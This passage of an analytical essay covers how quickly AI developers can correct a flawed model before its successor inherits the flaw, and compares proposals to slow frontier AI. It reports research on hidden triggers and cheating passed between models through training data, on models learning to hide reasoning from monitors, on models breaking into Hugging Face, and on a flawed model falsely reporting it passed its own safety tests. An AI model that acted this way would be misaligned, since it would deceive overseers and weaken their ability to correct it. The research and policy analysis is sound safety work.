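| Research speed | Correction interval | Correction time without AI | Time to spare | Correction time with AI | Time to spare |
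|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 16 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 2x | 8 | 10 | −2 | 7 | 1 |
| 5x | 3.2 | 10 | −6.8 | 5.2 | −2 |
| 10x | 1.6 | 10 | −8.4 | 4.6 | −3 |

At twice the old speed, the company finishes the correction in time only if AI helps. At five or ten times the old speed, it finishes too late even with AI's help.

For the general formula, let P be the weeks of preparation at the old speed, H the weeks of correction that AI can hasten, F the weeks that it can't, and f the factor by which AI speeds up H. The company is in time if F + H/f is no more than P/s, so the highest safe research speed is:

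s = P / (F + H/f)

With no AI help, f is 1 and the limit is P/(F + H). If AI speeds up correction as much as it speeds up research, f equals s and the limit becomes (P − H)/F. If AI does its share of the correction instantly, the limit is P/F, which is 4 in this example. Beyond four times the old speed, the 4 weeks of human work alone take longer than the interval, so no amount of AI help is enough. The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

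The company needs far more help from AI as it approaches that ceiling. If AI doubles the speed of research, it has to do its share of the correction 1.5 times as fast. At 3x, it has to do that share 4.5 times as fast, and at 3.5x, 10.5 times as fast. Above 2.5x, AI has to speed up its share of the correction more than it speeds up research. Lermen expects AI to speed up research more, because capabilities are easier to measure than alignment.

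The next table changes one input at a time by two weeks and gives the limit on research speed.

| Change to the example | No AI help | Same speed-up as research | Instant AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6x | 2.5x | 4x |
| Preparation takes 18 weeks | 1.8x | 3x | 4.5x |
| Preparation takes 14 weeks | 1.4x | 2x | 3.5x |
| AI can hasten 4 weeks of correction instead of 6 | 2x | 3x | 4x |
| AI can hasten 8 weeks instead of 6 | 1.3x | 2x | 4x |
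| 2 weeks can't be hastened instead of 4 | 2x | 5x | 8x |
| 6 weeks can't be hastened instead of 4 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.7x |

Without AI help, cutting two weeks has the same effect whichever part of the work they come from. With AI help, cutting two weeks from the human part raises the limit from 2.5x to 5x, while cutting them from AI's part raises it only to 3x. A company that expects research to accelerate would therefore gain most from shortening the work that must still happen at human speed, for example by deciding in advance who can stop a training run.

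The time people need also depends on the flaw. Chan and colleagues note that in mostly digital areas such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up defences as well as attacks. In biology, people still have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. Four weeks would be far too short if correcting a mistake included undoing biological harm.

If preparation sped up by 1.9x, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic's pace of progress, the imaginary company would finish about nine days early with AI's help and 11 days late without it. The real company's figures could easily differ enough to change either result.

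### When the correction comes late

A late correction can still be useful. At 5x, with AI's help, the correction is ready two weeks into the successor's eight-week training run, so restarting the run would waste only two weeks of computation.

At 10x, a correction made without AI's help is ready 8.4 weeks after the run starts, when the successor is already finished. The company then has two flawed models and a fix designed for the weaker one. The successor may also have started work on the next generation.

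Frequent updates make this worse. If the company updates its model every four weeks, as in the earlier illustration, it will begin two updates of the flawed model before a ten-week correction is ready.

All of this matters most if the flaw would reach the successor in the first place. Some flaws do and some don't.

### How flaws pass through training data

The simplest way for a flaw to pass from one model to the next is through text that the flawed model wrote. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5. The reward for the Nerdy personality had encouraged the habit of mentioning these creatures. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4 did without it.

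A word filter can remove examples like these once somebody knows what to look for. OpenAI's list grew to include raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

Small flaws can also grow as they pass from model to model. In an older research agenda, Pope imagined a model with a slight bias against some group of people. Its developers ask it to remove implausible texts from the training data, and it removes too many of those favourable to the group. The next model learns from what is left, becomes more biased and filters the data more harshly. Pope considered changes to data riskier than changes to training algorithms, because models get most of their behaviour from data.

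Filters don't work on a trait that leaves no visible trace in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. They instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest, and the second copy came to prefer the same animal.

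Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. If they do, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also moves it towards the teacher's other behaviour. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this suggested the effect might need a shared starting point.

Later experiments found the effect in ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrase unrelated text, then strictly filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. Training on the remaining paraphrases raised students' preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference transferred even when the text contradicted it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the transfer through paraphrases in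 another model, with tigers as the favourite animal.

A tendency to cheat is closer to the flaws that worry developers than a harmless preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher model so that it always tried to hack a chess program instead of playing fairly, then trained student models on number sequences it wrote. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher.

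In the same study, a teacher model passed a hidden trigger on to a student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, trained only on numbers the teacher generated, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. A developer who tested the student without using the trigger would not have noticed this behavior.

### How far subliminal learning goes

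The effect is much weaker between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few per cent, up from none.

Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically with small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it makes a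 large difference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when they changed the model's standing instructions. One student model named wolves 50% of the time under the instructions used in training and 13% of the time with no instructions, compared with 9% before training.

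Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model had only 160 million parameters. The chess experiment used LoRA, so its result may not hold for a company that trains all of a model's weights.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the signal can be removed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that small changes, such as shuffling the numbers, destroy it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, 40–92% of the transfer survived in one family of models and 5–36% in another. Scrambling the data is therefore not a reliable way to remove the signal.

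The practical risk is greatest for updates, because an updated model shares its predecessor's weights. For a newly pretrained successor, there is more evidence for concern about visible habits in the data than about invisible ones.

### Grading and code

A flawed model can influence its successor without writing any of the successor's training text. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher only provided its probability for each possible next word. The preference still passed to the student, even with a few hundred distinct texts. These probabilities are much more detailed than the single score a grader usually gives, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about grading.

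*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied misaligned teachers and found that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer while the data determines its size. If so, cleaning the data would reduce the problem, but the company would also have to stop using the flawed model as a teacher.

Faults in training code can persist across several models. Developers read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. If a grader also sees that reasoning, training can teach the model to omit incriminating thoughts. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the grading system in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

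Redwood Research thinks someone could have spotted the error in the two earlier models in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a reasonably reliable check. It guesses that separate teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking them all, so the cause may have been ordinary human disorganisation. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more development to AI, partly because today's models try hardest at work that someone might check.

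The cases above did not require a model to intend harm, but Chan and colleagues raise the more alarming possibility that a misaligned model could deliberately "poison" its successor's development.

### Which flaws retraining removes

Whether a flaw survives depends on where it came from and how the company builds the next model.

| Source of the flaw | Successor made by updating the flawed model | Successor pretrained from scratch |
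|---|---|---|
| A quirk of the flawed model's own training run | Remains unless new training removes it | Probably disappears |
| Model-written text with visible signs of the flaw | Remains, and the text may strengthen it | Can return unless someone filters the text |
| Model-written text with no visible signs | Remains, and the text may strengthen it | Weak in experiments so far |
| A reward, grader or piece of training code that the company reuses | Remains | Can return until someone repairs the source |

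If a flaw is only a quirk of one training run and the company is about to pretrain a new model, missing the deadline matters much less. The flawed model can still do harm while it is in use, but its successor should not have the problem. The break-even calculation matters most for flaws that could carry over to later models, and engineers can't tell which kind of flaw they have until they know what caused it.

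### More generations, more chances

Faster research also produces more models, and each new model is another chance to correct the last one's mistakes. The imaginary company makes about two models a year at the old speed and five a year when research is ten times faster. If each model's tests independently had a 50% chance of catching a particular flaw, the flaw would go undetected through two models' tests 25% of the time and through five models' tests about 3% of the time.

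A company tends to reuse its tests, so if they miss a flaw once, they are likely to miss it again. Anthropic's grading error affected three models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake, and discovered it after building a system that automatically scanned earlier training runs. This was a new kind of check, which OpenAI could run on old models as well as new ones.

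More frequent generations don't always bring a corrected model sooner, either. At the old speed, the imaginary company's first corrected model arrives 24 weeks after the flawed model's first use. At 2x without AI's help, the correction just misses the next training run and has to wait for the second, so the corrected model arrives in week 32. At 10x the correction also has to wait for the second run, but the runs come so quickly that the corrected model arrives in week 19.

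Very fast research can therefore help in calendar time. But by week 19 the company has used a flawed successor for more than nine weeks, and that successor is 96 weeks ahead of the original model at the old pace of progress. This hardly matters if the flaw is a fondness for goblins, but if the successor writes security code or judges whether other models are safe, the harm from one flawed generation could far outweigh the benefit of replacing it five weeks earlier.

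The argument from more generations holds for flaws that do limited harm, show up in tests and can be fixed in a way that still works on stronger models. It fails if a single bad generation can do lasting damage or, as Lermen fears, resist correction.

### Stopping when a flaw turns up

Developers can also postpone the next model once they find a flaw, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had traced the break-in to its own models.

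With AI's help, the imaginary company has to delay the successor by only 4 − 10/s weeks, where s is the speedup. That is two weeks at 5x, three at 10x, and never more than four. Without AI's help, the delay at 10x is 8.4 weeks.

A short pause can put a company far behind because competitors can do so much in the meantime. At 10x speed, a rival makes as much progress during a three-week delay as it would have made in 30 weeks at the old pace. Even at today's speed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in the announcement that StanislavKrym reproduces, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

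A developer can therefore rely on stopping a run if it knows about the flaw, the people who know have the power to halt it, and the company will accept the consequences. All three conditions must hold before the model can resist. OpenAI only partly met the first condition in summer 2026, because the people leading its response in early July didn't know what colleagues had already seen.

A company has no reason to stop for a flaw it hasn't detected. If managers know about a flaw, they can estimate how long the repair will take and hold back the successor until the repair is done. They can also take the model off sensitive work and keep its output out of the training data. A model with an undetected flaw carries on writing code and grading answers, which leaves the company more to trace and redo if it ever finds out.

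The flaw may also get worse in the meantime. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that training had then reinforced the cheating.

Some flaws make others harder to find. If training has taught a model to hide its reasoning, developers who see it misbehave may conclude that it made an honest mistake. Redwood Research adds that companies might use such a model's reasoning to start training later models, which could then partly inherit the tendency to hide their reasoning.

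A delay helps with an undiscovered flaw only if the company chooses it without waiting for a problem to appear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for this kind of slowdown, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic's six-week delay in November was also precautionary, since no incident had prompted it. Extra weeks help people find a hidden flaw only if they spend some of that time looking for problems their existing tests would miss.

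## Judging proposals to gain time

Slowing AI development can help developers correct mistakes in two ways. It can delay very capable AI, which gives everyone longer to prepare, and it can guarantee a minimum time to check each new model before it affects the next one. A proposal can do one and hardly any of the other. For example, a company could reach a dangerous level of capability a year later than it otherwise would have, yet still start training each new model the day after it first uses the previous one. Another company could check every model for two weeks and reach that level only a month later.

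| Proposal | Does it delay very capable AI? | Does it guarantee time to check each model? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Yes, by weeks or months | Yes, before the model helps to improve later ones |
| One delayed training run | By a few days | Only before that run |
| Cap on research compute | Yes, by about a year | No |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Partly, since post-training can continue | Only if checks are a condition for raising the limit |
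| Approval based on a safety case | For as long as approval takes | No fixed minimum |

The durations in the table come from people at the AI Futures Project, which does advocacy as well as forecasting. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Waiting periods

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

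Anthropic's own 14-day version applies to any model that advances the frontier and exempts safety and security work. Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration. These are the middle values of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only significant improvements, so it could produce a shorter delay.

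Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two sets of figures are close, but they only weakly confirm each other because both come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model.

Waiting to use a new model delays AI progress by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the best model the company is already using, which is only slightly behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, the company does research that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. A 14-day wait loses about three. These losses accumulate with each generation, so ten generations with 60-day waits would put the company 120 days behind, twice the length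 of a single wait.

The losses grow as progress speeds up, because a 60-day-old model is then further behind the newest one. This is why the modelled delay is longer for TED-AI than for SAR. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents this as an advantage, since the rule slows research most when research is fastest. People who doubt that AI progress will accelerate sharply should expect the rule to slow them down only a little. The same essay suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

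A waiting period also protects the successor from the new model's mistakes for a known length of time. In the invented timeline, model A's first contribution to B would move from day 3 to day 60 or day 90. The team has explained A's flaw by day 60 but doesn't have a fix that it has finished checking until day 90. Staff could still use A for other work during the wait, and customers might get it before the company's own capabilities researchers do, so people would have plenty of chances to notice the flaw.

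But the company could start training B during A's wait, with help from older models. A would not have corrupted B's code or data, but the developers would have committed to B's design before they could learn from A.

A stricter version would block nearly all internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a fingerprint of the exact weights, then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The minimum might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because problems with long tasks or large groups of agents take longer to appear. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it.

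The wait would give testers a guaranteed period before the correction interval begins. It would help less with flaws like GPT-4o's flattery, which got through testing and became obvious once people used the model. annawang chose not to block further training during the wait, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

### Delayed training runs

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a pretraining run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this estimate is probably slightly too low.

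The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks with the models they already have. With the invented numbers above, six weeks without the next model would set research back about eight days. The actual estimate is even lower, presumably because the January run will start with better methods than a November run could have used and should therefore produce a better model.

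In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". It could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumes, and competitors could steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland therefore considers slowing both software progress and training runs much more effective than slowing training runs alone.

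The delay looks far more useful for fixing today's models. Six extra weeks before B's pretraining would lengthen the correction interval in the invented timeline from 122 days to 164 and almost triple the time to spare, from 22 days to 64. A company can therefore gain a lot of time to correct one generation while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay doesn't gain time before successors made by giving an existing model more post-training, because the company can start those at any time.

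How the company uses the time matters too. Parekh reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving. Extra staff could shorten the correction time, an effect that neither modelled delay includes.

### Caps on research compute

A company could also slow its research by giving it fewer chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities research, including the training of more capable models, to 15% of a company's computing power. In their example, a company without a limit uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. With the limit, it would move most of the freed computing power to serving customers and safety work.

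The people proposing a 15% cap roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any one detail. They also say that a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they are not overselling the cap.

A large effect is plausible if research depends on labour and experiment compute with equal weights. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If labour stays the same, software progress falls to about half its previous speed. If AI does all the research and runs on the same restricted chips, labour falls by the same factor, and software progress drops to less than a quarter of its previous speed.

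A cap that halved the speed of research would slow the imaginary company from five times the old speed to about 2.4 times, just inside the limit at which it can still correct mistakes in time with AI's help. But the cap would not guarantee any time for checking, because a company could obey it and still start the next training run before anyone had examined the last model.

A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as a company buys chips. At the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, 15% of a company's chips would equal 64% of its current stock in just under two years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that keeping the percentage constant adds most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels, although extra time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

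Waiting periods have a small effect at first and a larger one later, the opposite of caps, so elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two. If they had to choose, they would rate caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Tadepalli also favours restricting research compute, arguing that this compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Companies could agree to limit how good a pretrained model may become, instead of restricting what goes into research. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using pretraining loss as a shared measure. He thinks most methods for improving AI draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, so better prediction is a good guide to overall progress. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until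 they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete set of rules would have to make up for them.

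One advantage of a loss limit over a limit on training compute is that better algorithms can't get around it. If researchers find a way to reach the same loss with half the calculation, they can train a stronger model under a compute limit but not under a loss limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason.

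How much time a limit gains depends on how fast loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

The proposal to limit pre-training perplexity has a serious gap because developers can still improve models through post-training. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed OpenAI's o3, which scored higher on capability despite its worse loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to reach SAR with more post-training alone.

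They also explain how a company could game the measure. A model could give the letter Z no chance of appearing and still be very capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes to training. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

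Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, though they prefer other measures. They expect that companies could start with an imperfect standard and amend it. Pachocki himself recognises several of the problems, including that companies are hard to compare and that the limit does not cover progress outside pretraining.

The milestone is the useful part of Pachocki's idea for correcting mistakes. If it required companies to show that they had found and fixed known kinds of flaw, the limit would last as long as the correction took. But a company could meet a milestone that required only a general improvement in monitoring while a particular flaw remained.

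### Approval based on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under a safety-case approach, a company would need approval of its safety case before it trained or deployed a model. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could then block models with unacceptable risks, including those meant only for internal use.

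In principle, this matches the delay to the time a correction needs better than any fixed number of days could. A harmless quirk would cause little delay, while a dangerous flaw could hold up the successor for months. The AI Futures Project points out that it could also reward companies for steps that a simple slowdown would not, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily.

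In the group's example, three companies are each allowed a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per month. Over 18 months, the total chance of takeover would be 42%, compared with the 75% the group assumes at full speed. The group admits that its threshold is "enormously high" by the standards of aviation, but thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to keep the risk even that low.

Approval also depends on somebody measuring such risks correctly, and companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could use the process to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a cap that applied equally to everyone. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models but, for now, prefers compute caps to making progress depend on safety evidence.

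The two approaches also differ in how they treat unknown flaws. Lifland distinguishes between conditional pacing, which slows development only if a risk assessment or test shows a need for it, and unconditional pacing, which always applies. If nobody has noticed that model A overstates its results, A could pass its safety case, especially if A helped run the tests. An unconditional wait would still give people time to find the flaw.

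### Who pays for the extra safety work

Caps and pauses raise the question of what companies should do with the chips they stop using for capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers the related question of where the computing power for safety research should come from. A company could take it from customers, which would not change when new capabilities arrive, or from capabilities research, which would delay them.

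In the baseline, a company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and takes 18 months to go from full coding automation to TED-AI. Halving the share for capabilities research slows that research to about 71% of its baseline speed, because speed is proportional to the square root of compute.

Gan divides the danger into a risk for each month that companies operate at a given capability level and a risk for each increase in capability. Slower progress exposes people to the monthly risk for longer, but it also lets researchers learn more about safety before the next increase. Safety knowledge reduces all later risk, so it is best to spend heavily on safety research early.

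In the model, if customers gave up about two months' worth of service over the whole period to allow more safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger started lower. Cutting capabilities research as well would reduce the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

Whether the company loses less by taking compute for safety work from customers or from capabilities research depends on what happens when the race to TED-AI ends. If the company can then use all its capabilities compute to serve customers, their share rises to 95%. Delaying that increase would be a large loss, so the compute for safety work should come from customers. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45%, and the compute should come from capabilities research. The better source changes when the customers' share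 after the race is 63.5%.

The answer also changes if a company initially devotes more than about 64% of its compute to capabilities research. According to one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan sees this as a reason to take resources for safety work from research.

Gan takes the 18-month timetable and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and describes the output as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The results therefore do not independently confirm that slowing down is worthwhile or that it is unnecessary. The model is more useful for showing that a company can reduce risk without gaining time, by getting more safety work done in the time it has.

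### Hidden chips and exempt work

A company could evade a waiting period by running its new model on chips the auditors don't know about, using a competitor's new model, or paying an outside company to do the research. Lifland argues that enforcing almost any limit on AI research therefore requires a verified account of all the company's computing power, even if the limit doesn't mention computing power.

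Larsen and Dean suggest that companies log every job with the chip time it used and who ran it, then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. An outside auditor would check the totals before publication. In the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. This figure is also their own, and no company has tested it under a binding cap.

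Companies could weaken a waiting period without hiding anything, by releasing many small improvements that each fall short of "significantly greater capabilities". To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger the rule.

Exemptions for safety work are harder to design. A waiting period with no exemption could slow the research needed to correct the model. But a company could exploit an exemption by labeling capabilities research as safety research, and much legitimate work contributes to both. An exemption also allows a flawed model to affect safety research. Model A could not write code for Model B during Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it could run safety tests on itself and report that it had passed.

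The AI Futures Project has a clever way to discourage mislabelling. It would reserve a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research, and companies would generally have to publish the results and code. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might not want to use their best models and methods in research they have to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start with a share of around 5% and experiment with the rules. It would also like to exempt safety work from waiting periods, but would drop the exemption if companies exploited it.

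### Rivals and China

A company that slows down alone risks being overtaken by a competitor. National rules could solve this problem among American companies, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination between them would need government support for legal reasons. International limits are harder because, as Scientific American points out, rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and no treaty obliges them to.

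In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The AI Futures Project puts it at about 4 to 8 months. If China did not slow down, a 60-to-90-day wait could use up 3.5 to 5 months, a large part of this lead. A year's delay could use up all of it.

Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese companies train models on the output of American models and use methods that American companies discovered. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead might give China a stronger model to steal.

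Parrack (2026) goes further in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that should matter more as AI takes over research and other work. A leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could give up some of that speed to improve safety and still keep pace.

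If both companies started with 64% of their compute in capabilities research and only the American one cut its share to 15%, the American company would have about 18% less research compute than its rival, and its research would be roughly 10% slower. A cap of about 18% would give them equal research compute. So on Parrack's figures, the American company would lose its advantage in research speed under a 15% cap, but would still have far more chips than its rival for customers and defence.

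Parrack also suggests that going more slowly might lose little time overall, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety reasons, and considers how the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its chips or if American controls on chip exports broke down.

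### Whether anything short of a pause is enough

Some people think all these measures are too weak. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

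Amodei opposes a pause, arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht prefers adjusting the speed of AI development to how well institutions are coping, but warns that nobody has agreed on what this means or how to enforce it.

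Some AI progress could also continue during a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would stop frontier training. But companies could prepare training data in advance, and their researchers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. Lifland expects to need many years, and a delay that long would probably require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

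A 60-day wait is far shorter than Amodei's own target. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days is about a third of a year. The 15% cap might provide a year, but Larsen and Dean would use that time mainly to establish a longer-lasting international agreement.
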